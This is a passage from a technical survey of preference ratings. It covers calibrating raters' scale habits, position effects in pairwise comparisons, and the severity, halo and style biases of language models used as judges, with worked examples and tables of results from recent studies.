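X wins two of the three comparisons, but Y has the higher average because its one win is by five points. If Y had won the third prompt by only one point, the comparison results would be the same, but X would have the higher average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that no training method that uses only which response won can always select the model people prefer overall, because such data do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

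These results compare a set of ratings with the ranking derived from it, so they do not show that ratings are better to collect. People who make comparisons never write down ratings first, and producing a rating can add noise, even though ratings carry extra information. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments in which some people gave numerical answers and others compared the same items. Orderings derived from the numbers typically contained more errors than the orderings people gave directly.

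### One score from each of two raters

Scores are hardest to use when two raters have no items in common. As the first section noted, Wang and Shah prove that a partly random rule can do better than guessing even when each rater gives only one score and nothing is known about the raters' scale habits. Many researchers have concluded that, without knowing those habits, only the order of each rater's own scores is worth keeping. A single score has no order, so that approach would leave only guessing.

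Their setting has two items and two raters, and a coin toss decides who scores which. Each rater's scores must rise with quality but may otherwise be distorted in any way. A rule that uses no randomness always gives the same answer for the same scores and assignment. The proof that no such rule can beat guessing for every pair of raters needs only two cases:

- Suppose the rule always picks the item with the higher score. If one rater's lowest score is above the other's highest, the rule picks whatever the lenient rater happened to get, and is right half the time.
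- Suppose the rule sometimes picks the item with the lower score. Then there are two raters who use the scale identically and whose scores for the two items trigger that choice. The rule is wrong in at least one of the two assignments, so it is right at most half the time.

The rule that does beat guessing picks the higher-scored item with this probability:

(1 + w(gap)) / 2, where for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

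The gap is the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item 75%, and a gap of 7 gives it 94%. Any other w works if it rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1.

To see why this works, call the better item's score minus the worse item's score its lead. A negative lead means that the scores are in the wrong order. Adding the leads from the two possible assignments gives:

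(rater 1's score for the better item − rater 2's score for the worse) + (rater 2's score for the better item − rater 1's score for the worse)

Rearranging this puts each rater's own scores together:

(rater 1's score for the better item − rater 1's score for the worse) + (rater 2's score for the better item − rater 2's score for the worse)

Each rater would score the better item higher, so both brackets are positive and the two leads add up to more than zero. If one assignment puts the items in the wrong order, the other therefore puts them in the right order by a larger gap. The rule gives larger gaps more weight, so it gains more from the good assignment than it loses from the bad one.

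*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives an example with two items worth 4 and 7. Rater 1 would score them 1 and 5, and rater 2 would score them 6 and 8.

| Assignment | Score for the item worth 4 | Score for the item worth 7 | Better item's lead | Chance that the rule picks the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gets the worse item | 1 | 8 | 7 | 94% |
| Rater 2 gets the worse item | 6 | 5 | −1 | 25% |

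The average is 59%. Always picking the higher score would be right in the first assignment and wrong in the second, so it would average 50%.

Wang and Shah show that comparing mean or median scores can do no better than guessing, even when a large pool of raters is split evenly between two items. For example, one rater may add so many points that whichever item that rater receives has the higher mean. Pairing the raters at random, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always beats guessing. Scores also help in ranking many items when each rater scores two. The raters' own orderings leave the order of some neighbouring items undecided, and applying the rule to these items makes the correct full ranking more likely than any method based on orderings alone.

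The rule is guaranteed only to beat 50%, and the advantage can be tiny. It is also less accurate than picking the higher score when the raters are good. In Wang and Shah's simulation, with qualities between 0 and 1, the rule was right a little over 60% of the time when both raters reported the true values, while picking the higher score would have been right every time. When one rater added a full point, the rule was right about 54% of the time, and picking the higher score was no better than guessing.

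The rule also depends on the units of the scale. On a 0–100 scale, the formula above gives the higher score a 98% chance when the gap is 20 points, so the rule is almost the same as picking the higher score. A developer would have to rescale the gaps first, and would have no obvious way to choose the scaling without some knowledge of the raters.

The proof also requires random assignment and raters whose scores agree with their own rankings. Wang and Shah extend it to scores with random noise, but they warn that it doesn't suit quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may contradict the order they would give and comparing items is often faster than scoring them. They had conference reviews in mind, where raters spend much longer on each item, but some preference data come from quick crowdsourced tasks.

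### Least-squares calibration

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, assume more about the raters and recover much more. The analyst first chooses a family of possible scale habits, such as all straight lines with a positive slope or all rising curves. The method then looks for item qualities and one line or curve per rater that explain the scores with as little error as possible:

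score = rater's function(quality + error), with the smallest possible sum of squared errors

If each rater's scores are a linear function of item quality with no random error, the method can recover every item's quality exactly, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale. Tan and colleagues prove when this is possible. Their procedure starts with each rater as a separate group and repeatedly merges any two groups that have scored at least two items in common. Recovery is guaranteed only if one group ends up covering all the items. For models with an offset but no slope, MacKay and colleagues needed only one shared item per link. Estimating the slope requires the second item, as in the formula with two references.

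Tan and colleagues simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers. Each reviewer scored five papers on their own linear scale. For each method, the table shows how many of the papers it placed in the top 10% belonged there. It also shows a test on real peer-graded homework, where the aim was to identify the better half according to the teaching assistants' grades.

| Method | Simulation, no random error | Simulation with random error | Real homework |
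|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 40.0% | 39.2% | 80.9% |
| Least squares, any rising curve | 91.7% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Least squares, straight lines | 100% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The straight-line version was more than twice as accurate as plain averaging in the simulations, but only 1.3 percentage points more accurate on the homework. The simulated reviewers had exactly the habits that the method assumes. Real students may have had more complicated habits, or may have differed too little in how they used the scale for a correction to help much. The version that allows any rising curve did worse than plain averaging on the homework, probably because it is flexible enough to fit random errors as well.

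Wang and Shah's rule needs only random assignment, but it guarantees just a small advantage over a coin toss. Least-squares calibration can recover the responses' actual qualities if raters score some of the same items and each rater's scores are roughly linear in quality. A developer can create this overlap with little extra work by having every rater score the same two reference responses, one weak and one strong. Real raters' scores are noisy, so two of them give an unreliable estimate of a rater's slope, and a few more references would be worth adding.

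## Does the order of two responses change the choice?

In every comparison, one response comes first or appears on the left, and some raters favour that position whatever response it holds. Comparisons remove a rater's offset, but they can add a position effect, which also differs between raters. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders, but this corrects less than developers often assume.

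### A position term for each rater

The Bradley–Terry model needs one more term to allow for position. For rater k:

P(k chooses the first response) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + β_k)

β_k is the rater's position effect in log-odds. A rater with a β of 1 chooses the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time, and a rater with a β of −1 chooses it 27% of the time.

Statisticians have long used an order-effect term to account for the advantage of the home team in sport and of white in chess. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces the term to Davidson and Beaver, who added it to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and to David, who combined it with ties in 1988. These models assume that the effect is equally large for strong and weak competitors.

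Take responses A and B from the first section, where B is one unit better, and let a unit of quality equal a unit of log-odds. A rater without a position effect would choose B 73% of the time in either order. Two raters with strong and opposite habits behave very differently:

| Rater | Chance of choosing B when A comes first | Chance of choosing B when B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the first response (β = 1.5) | 38% | 92% |
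| Favours the second response (β = −1.5) | 92% | 38% |

If a developer always shows response A first, raters with different position biases can disagree about B as sharply as a severe and a lenient rater would. Swapping the responses reverses the direction of a position effect but doesn't change a rater's leniency, so a developer can measure position effects by varying the order.

A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot learn the position effect directly. But if raters favour the second response, and one language model's responses appear second more often, the reward model will learn to score that model's style too highly.

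### When position and quality cannot be separated

Suppose a developer compares every response with a reference and always shows the reference first. Each choice depends on the reference's quality plus the rater's β, minus the response's quality. Adding 1 to the reference's quality and subtracting 1 from every β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A rater who often chooses the reference may think it is good or may favour whichever response comes first.

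If the same rater judges all the other responses, β does not change their ranking, and neither does the rater's taste for the reference. But the ambiguity does affect any claim that a response beats the reference. Developers often want to make that comparison when the reference comes from an existing product.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that one rater's comparisons can separate position from quality if and only if they meet two conditions. The comparisons must form a connected graph, as in MacKay and colleagues' rule for offsets, and the graph must contain a loop around which the position effects do not cancel.

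When we go around a loop of responses and add up the log-odds that each one beats the next, the qualities cancel because each response's quality enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Comparing a response with the next one also adds β if that response was shown first and subtracts β if it was shown second, so any remainder is a multiple of β.

For example, let A, B and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and let the rater's β be 0.5. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and A first against C, the log-odds for the first response are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.5, which is β. We can always calculate β from a loop of three comparisons, because three terms of +β or −β cannot add up to zero. A loop of four may not give β, because its terms can cancel. A pair that the rater sees in both orders is a loop of two, and it does give β.

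Comparisons with a single reference form a star, which has no loops. Randomising the order does not create a loop if the rater compares each response with the reference only once. A loop requires the rater to see at least one response both before and after the reference. When evaluating whole language models over many prompts, random order is usually enough, because each model comes before the reference on some prompts and after it on others.

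Swapped pairs are also safer evidence of an order effect than loops of three comparisons, because a loop can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to position. For example, a rater may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity.

### Better responses or a better position?

Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. The dataset has roughly 9,000 pairs before filtering, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points. But the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour what they read last.

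The helpfulness scores don't show which explanation is right. The same raters gave the scores and the choices while seeing both responses, so either cause would produce a gap in both. The gaps are almost equal (5.1 and 5.4 points), which suggests that choosing added little to the gap already in the scores, but the scores may still contain position effects.

The position effect could also be larger than 5.1 points. If the second responses were slightly worse on average, it would have to be larger to produce the same gap. Showing the same pairs to new raters in reverse order would test whether quality or position explains the gap. If the responses originally shown second still won when shown first, they were better, but if the responses now shown second won, the raters favoured that position.

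Shuffling the responses after raters have chosen can stop a model that reads both responses from learning to favour one position, but it cannot correct a label that a rater gave because of the original order. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time when positions were random. If the raters saw the responses in random order, this would suggest that they didn't favour either position overall. But the paper's wording leaves open the possibility that the researchers shuffled stored pairs before showing them to language models, in which case the human figure would be 50% whatever the raters' habits.

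### Raters who click one side

Crowdsourcing studies give the clearest evidence that position effects differ between people. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, estimated a position effect for each rater in four datasets. In one dataset, 94 volunteers made 14,011 comparisons among 30 photographs of faces, choosing the older person in each pair.

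Xu and colleagues assumed that most raters have no position effect and looked for the exceptions. With so many raters, some will seem to favour a side by chance. To limit these false alarms, they paired each rater's position term with a decoy, a made-up term with similar statistical properties but no real link to the rater's choices. The number of decoys that look important indicates how many real terms look important by luck. The researchers set the method to keep false alarms to about 10% of the raters it flagged.

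It flagged 17 of the 94 raters, who had made about 12% of the comparisons. Eleven favoured the left and six the right. Three had clicked only one side, which is easy to spot, but most mixed habit with judgment. One rater chose the left 213 times and the right 66 times, while another chose the left 90 times and the right 270 times. If we ignore differences between the photographs, these counts correspond to position effects of about 1.2 and −1.1, similar in size to those in the worked examples.

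Click counts alone are not enough to identify raters who favor one side. In a second dataset, where people chose the harder of two texts, two raters clicked left all six times. The method flagged only the one whose choices matched the overall ranking three times. The other rater's choices matched it five times, and that rater may have clicked left because the harder text was usually there.

The number of flagged raters varied with the task:

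| Task | Raters | Comparisons | Flagged raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older? | 94 | 14,011 | 17 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Which university is more attractive? | 340 | 8,823 | 36 |

In the fourth dataset, on image quality, Xu and colleagues examined one reference image in detail. All 20 flagged raters for that image favoured the left, and 13 had never clicked the right. One cause was that the platform selected the left button by default, so a lazy rater could submit an answer without choosing one. A developer can prevent this by leaving both buttons unselected.

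A position effect can also be mistaken for unusual preferences. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) gave each rater both a position term and a personal ranking of the items in a companion paper, *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*. On the photographs of faces, this cut the error in predicting held-out choices by 22% compared with using one ranking for everyone, though the paper does not separate the two terms' contributions. On the image-quality data, nine of the ten raters whose personal rankings stood out most had clicked one side all or nearly all the time. Without the position term, an analyst might have thought these raters had distinctive preferences.

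Many of these raters were probably careless, and looking at two faces takes far less effort than reading two long responses. The results show that position effects vary between people, but they don't measure how large those effects are among trained raters of AI responses.

### Two weaker tests of people

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to rating AI responses in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They tested 75 people on 750 pairs of model responses, with each pair shown in both orders, and counted how often the choice went to the same position twice. Counting only the position that people favoured more, the average was 20%, compared with 32% for Vicuna, a small open model, and about 25% for random choice.

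The human figure doesn't establish a position effect. A rater without one who picks the better response 72% of the time, independently in each order, will choose the first position twice in 20% of pairs and the second position twice in another 20%. What reveals a position effect is the difference between these two shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a position term, the quality gap drops out of their ratio:

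β = ½ × log(share choosing first twice / share choosing second twice)

Vicuna chose whichever response came first in both orders for 32% of pairs and whichever came second for 17%, so its β is about 0.3. For GPT-4, the shares were 17% and 6%, which give a β of about 0.5. GPT-4 therefore favored the first position more strongly, even though swapping the order changed its choice in fewer pairs. Koo and colleagues give only the larger share for human raters, which is close to 20%. If the other share was also close to 20%, their raters had almost no position effect on average, but if it was 5%, β was about 0.7.

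In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, Dery (2022) found no significant tendency for students to favour projects they had seen earlier or later in a session (p = 0.39 and p = 0.91). The study tested viewing order, not the order of two responses within a comparison. It analysed grades from 244 students, who watched 8 to 12 class presentations and graded each from 1 to 5. Whenever a student gave two projects the same grade, the software asked which was better.

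The two projects in a comparison could be several presentations apart, so the result is weak evidence about two responses shown on one screen. The test also had little statistical power, because it appears to have compared only five proportions, one for each grade, with their simulated values. There is therefore still little direct evidence on how order affects people who read pairs of AI responses. Randomizing the order is a sensible precaution, although order is not known to be a problem.

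### Language models as the raters

Position effects are easier to measure in language models because a researcher can show them thousands of pairs in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 swapped pairs each. When the models had to pick a winner, the share of pairs on which they chose the same position in both orders ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

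*Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure, the distance between 50% and the rate at which a model chose the first response. Among 21 models, this distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models were closer to 50% than small, cheap ones, but model family did not predict the distance well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Pro, was 12.5 points away.

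These two measures can give different results. A model that chooses at random reverses its verdict on half of all pairs but favors neither position. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect result therefore shows that its errors were balanced, but its verdicts may still have changed after a swap. DeepSeek-V3.1's 53% could come from favoring one position, from randomness or from both.

Counting the choices for each position separates these cases. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this on SummEval, the dataset of news summaries, and fitted a position effect for each model:

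| Model | Chose first twice | Chose second twice | Fitted position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −2.35 |

The formula above gives larger effects for the same counts (−0.3, −1.2 and −3.3), possibly because Bayesian estimates start from a prior, which tends to shrink them. Either way, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose the second response in uncertain cases.

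Earlier studies mostly found that models favoured the first response, but many recent models favour the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI responses, found that most of its eight models favoured the second version. Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first, and only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference for either position in either test condition. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response over 60% of the time.

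Position bias can change how good the labels appear. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared a model's preference labels with people's choices. Agreement was 63.0% when the response people had chosen came first and 69.3% when it came second. Testing only one order would have given a result about three percentage points above or below the average of the two.

One position effect per model may not be enough either. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films, in both orders. Across the 27 runs that recorded positions, the share of items on which a model chose the same position twice ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Random choice would give 50%, so the median alone is weak evidence of a position effect. But in 18 of the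 runs, models chose the model-written text at significantly different rates depending on its position, whereas chance would produce one or two such runs.

The effect of order varied with the text and between runs. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when it judged product descriptions it had written itself, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. It chose its own descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% when only items with consistent verdicts were counted. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. An estimate from one task or run may therefore not apply to another.

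### What averaging both orders does

The usual remedy for order bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the choices. Two equally good responses then each win half the time, but real differences also look smaller.

Suppose B is one unit better than A and the rater's position effect, β, is 1. The log-odds of choosing B are 1 + 1 = 2 when B comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second, so the rater chooses B 88.1% of the time in the first order and 50.0% in the second. The mean is 69.0%, while a rater with no position effect would choose B 73.1% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, the correct gap.

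| Method | B's share of wins | Quality gap this implies |
|---|---|---|
| B always first | 88.1% | 2 |
| B always second | 50.0% | 0 |
| Random order, position ignored | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Both orders, choices averaged | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Both orders, reversals counted as ties worth half a win | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 88.1% | 2 |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 73.1% | 1 |

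Averaging the percentages from the two orders fails because, in one order, a position effect pushes the choice toward certainty, where the percentage can't rise or fall much further. B gains 15 points from coming first but loses 23 from coming second.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out how much of a small quality gap survives averaging. If p is the rater's chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses, the gap shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its true size:

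| Position effect β | Chance of choosing the first of two equal responses | Share of a small gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% |

Averaging thus shrinks the apparent slope and makes a rater who distinguishes quality well but strongly favours one position look like one who barely distinguishes quality. This shrinkage does not change the ranking of the responses when one rater judges them all, but it matters when different raters judge different responses, when training uses the size of a preference, or when a developer drops raters who seem insensitive to quality.

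Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset with 18 model raters. They estimated each rater's position effect on one set of prompts, then measured the rater's slope on other prompts with and without a position term. For the 15 raters with usable estimates, the observed shrinkage in slope closely matched the prediction (correlation 0.99). Adding the position term raised Llama-4-Scout's slope from 0.36 to 0.67.

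Showing the two responses in both orders and averaging the results did little harm for most of these raters. The median rater kept 93% of its position-adjusted slope, but Llama-4-Scout was unusual and kept 54%.

Adding the position term reduced prediction error (log loss) on held-out choices by 14–23% across four datasets. On three of them, it also changed which three raters ranked lowest in sensitivity to quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, the analysis ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4 when it left out position. When it included position, it ranked GPT-4 first and matched the ranking of all six models from human votes.

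In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, a model preferred human-edited videos to AI-edited ones 55.6% of the time when the human version came first and 20.2% when it came second. The paper reports the average, 37.9%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 36.0%, so averaging the percentages puts the result 1.9 points closer to 50%, a small difference compared with the 35-point swing between the two orders.

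Averaging log-odds requires a probability for each order, because a single choice is either 0 or 1 and the log-odds of both are infinite. A developer can get these probabilities from a language model's output probabilities or from many repeated choices. With single choices, a developer can instead correct for position by fitting the position term to the whole dataset.

Cai and colleagues add that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits averaged percentages exactly. With a β of 1, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.80, so two such steps should add up to 1.60, but a true gap of 2 appears as 1.67.

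### Reversals as ties

Some developers call a pair a tie when the choice changes with the order, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Counting each tie as half a win for both responses gives the same result as averaging. If training drops the ties instead, the quality gap is overstated rather than understated. In the example, B wins in both orders 44% of the time and A does so 6% of the time. B therefore wins 88% of the remaining pairs, and the gap appears to be 2 instead of 1.

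A tie also means something different for each rater. The Davidson model from an earlier section treats ties as evidence that two responses are close in quality. But when B is one unit better, a rater with a β of 1 reverses 50% of the time, and a rater with a β of 4 reverses 95% of the time. The second rater's ties are evidence of a strong habit and give almost no information about the responses.

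*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* avoids this confusion by letting models answer "equal" and reporting four outcomes separately: the same winner in both orders, "equal" in both, "equal" in only one, and a different winner in each order. Two "equal" answers are consistent, so combining them with reversals would hide how often a model's verdicts contradict each other.

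### Random order, with a record

Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many comparisons as showing it in both orders. If the analysis ignores position, both methods shrink the measured quality gaps by the same amount on average. If the developer records the random order and fits a position term for each rater, the analysis recovers the correct gap without anyone judging the same pair twice. Avoiding repeat judgments matters with human raters, who may remember their first answer and repeat it.

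Showing A first to one rater and B first to another does not reliably cancel position effects. If, of the two raters from the beginning of this section, the one who favours the first response sees A first and the one who favours the second sees B first, both position effects help A, and each rater chooses the better response, B, only 38% of the time. Swapping the order between raters cancels the effects only if the raters have the same position bias, or on average over many randomly assigned raters.

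The order of responses doesn't have to be perfectly balanced if the analysis accounts for position. Cai and colleagues arranged the data from five order-sensitive model raters so that only 5% of comparisons appeared in the swapped order. An analysis that ignored position became much worse at predicting human votes, while analyses with a position term for each rater remained stable on all three benchmarks.

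Measuring one person's position effect takes more data than most raters provide. For closely matched responses, the standard error of β is about 2 / √n after n comparisons, or 0.2 after 100. A hundred comparisons are therefore enough to detect a rater who clicks one side three quarters of the time. But if position caused the whole gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, the average effect would be only about −0.13, and detecting an effect that small in one rater would take roughly 950 comparisons. With fewer, a developer can estimate the average effect for the whole pool and shrink each rater's estimate toward it.

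## Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are faster and cheaper than people. The different scale habits of many human raters partly cancel out across a dataset, but a single model's habits affect every label in the same way.

A constant offset is the least harmful of these habits. If one model rates everything 10 points too low, the responses still keep their order. A habit that depends on the content, such as harshness toward short answers, does more damage. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why more data will not remove it. When raters score several AI systems on many prompts, the error in a system's average score has roughly this variance:

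error variance = (system-by-prompt variance / number of prompts) + (system-by-rater variance / number of raters)

The system-by-rater variance measures how much raters differ in which systems they favour. With one rater, adding more prompts does not reduce that term.

### How severe are model raters?

Three 2026 studies applied methods developed for human raters to language models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, examined ratings of hate speech. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined ratings of student essays and fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. Cong and colleagues examined ratings of the SummEval news summaries.

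| Study | Texts | Model raters | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and Boudol | Social media comments: one set of 70 and one of 5,990 | 9, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.4 | Part of a corpus with 11,143 raters |
| Sunkavalli | 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays | 12, from four providers | Online graders (Portuguese), two trained raters per essay (English) |
| Cong and colleagues | 1,600 summaries | 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters | 3 experts and 5 crowd workers |

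These studies concern ratings of text in general. None of them involved training a model on the ratings, so the consequences of their findings for preference training are still an inference.

In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, people answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol took each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty from the human answers, then used the many-facet Rasch model to estimate the severity of nine language models, meaning their reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 came closest, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away, at −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama therefore had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across a larger group of 33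 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

Most models scored essays more harshly than people did. Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays have a total score from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The two models' scores still correlated almost equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), because a constant offset does not affect correlation. A developer who chose a rater by its correlation with people would not notice the 219-point difference between the models' average scores.

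On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient model was 15–33% of the score range, while the two human raters differed by about 1%, although they were trained examiners and so a demanding comparison. The models' offsets on the Portuguese essays had a standard deviation of 64 points, or 6.4% of the scale. The offsets Raj estimated for PRISM's untrained raters had a standard deviation of about 11 points on a 100-point scale, but part of that spread reflects differences in their prompts and values.

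One offset per model cannot fully correct for severity, because severity also changes with the content and the instructions. All nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The models also readily applied the general label "hate speech" but were slow to label a comment as a call for genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of people chose the genocide label, compared with 11% of the models. In Sunkavalli's study, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation. Rewording the English instructions also changed which models were harshest, but rewording the Portuguese instructions mostly did not.

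### Do models use the whole scale?

Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Centrality and chance can both produce a pattern like this. A very high human score is probably due partly to luck, so any second rater will tend to score the same essay lower. The English essays allowed a fairer test because Sunkavalli could group them by one human rater's scores and compare the models with the other rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth.

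Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models' thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one answer is never the most likely one, whatever the comment. The models nevertheless agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement does not show that every answer category works. The problem may not lie with the models, since people's thresholds for the genocide question were also faulty, and the corpus's creators had reduced that question to two categories.

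When a rater scores several criteria, one overall impression can colour them all, which psychologists call halo. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between criterion scores that remains after accounting for essay quality and severity. In the planned test, it averaged 0.26 for models and 0.15 for people, but the models had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

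| English essay set | Models (median) | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli ran this second test only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The evidence is stronger for the remedy of asking for each criterion in a separate call, which cut the median halo of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. Developers who collect several attributes per response, as in HelpSteer2, could also try collecting each rating separately.

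### Which human remedies carry over?

Shared items are much easier to arrange with models than with people. Each of Sunkavalli's models scored every Portuguese essay three times, and all 110,571 calls in the study cost about $460. OpenAI's summary raters, by contrast, were linked to one another by only a handful of texts. But scores on shared items can only show how severe raters are relative to one another, so a developer also needs some items with trusted human scores.

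Sunkavalli tested per-rater correction with up to 100 such essays. The table shows the typical error on other Portuguese essays, averaged over the models:

| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Offset, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Offset and slope, from 100 essays | 154 |
| Flexible curve, from 100 essays | 178 |

As with PEBS, the offset produced most of the improvement, the slope added little, and most of the error remained. The flexible curve did worse because it also fitted the noise in the 100 essays.

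Shrinkage matters less for a model that has rated thousands of items, because the estimate of its bias is already precise. Shrinking that estimate toward the average model would also be hard to justify, since models are not independent draws from a population. In a test with five open models, Anand found that models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family.

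Averaging repeated scores from one model does not remove its bias either. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two calls per essay were enough for a stable score, but a stable score can still be 189 points too low. Stored answers can also hide variation between calls. In Anand's study, the raters at first looked perfectly consistent because 99.8% of repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer.

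Some of the remaining error comes from texts that are hard for language models but not for people. Cong and colleagues measured the difficulty of each combination of summary and criterion as the average gap between its actual scores and those the Rasch model predicted from quality, severity and criterion. They called a combination hard if its gap was above the median for that group of raters. Judging whether a summary matched its source was hard for models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard less often for models (35%) than for people (57%). Across all 6,400 combinations, human and model difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Noise may explain part of this, because each human value rests on eight ratings. Comparing two halves of the human group would show how high the correlation could have been.

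### Scores and comparisons from the same model

If a model's scores are unreliable, a developer can ask it to compare responses instead. Recent experiments disagree about whether this helps.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models rate responses from 1 to 7 and compare them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers had another model rewrite the losing response in each of a set of MT-Bench pairs to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and told it not to change any facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the comparisons, but only 9% when the higher score decided the winner. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparison strengthened models' preference for long and authoritative answers.

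The 35% has more than one possible explanation. Even a neutral rewrite can flip a close choice, and a clearer or more confident answer may really be better. Scores may also flip less often because they are less sensitive to any change, including real improvements.

A second test by Tripathi and colleagues answers some of these objections. They asked the models to judge only whether responses followed formatting rules, which software could check. When two responses followed all the rules and differed only in style, the models gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time but called them tied in only 2–7% of comparisons. When one response broke some rules, both scoring and comparison usually identified the better one. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two of the three rules, but barely affected the scores.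 This is good evidence that comparing responses led these models to give style more weight. The test used older open models and one easily checked criterion, so the result may not hold for newer models or for judgments of helpfulness.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that comparing responses had a large advantage over scoring them. One fixed version of GPT-5 did both on the same 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, with scores from 0 to 100.

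| | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference labels, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, so different responses often received the same score. When two responses tied but the reference labels favoured one, the comparison matched the labels 78.5% of the time.

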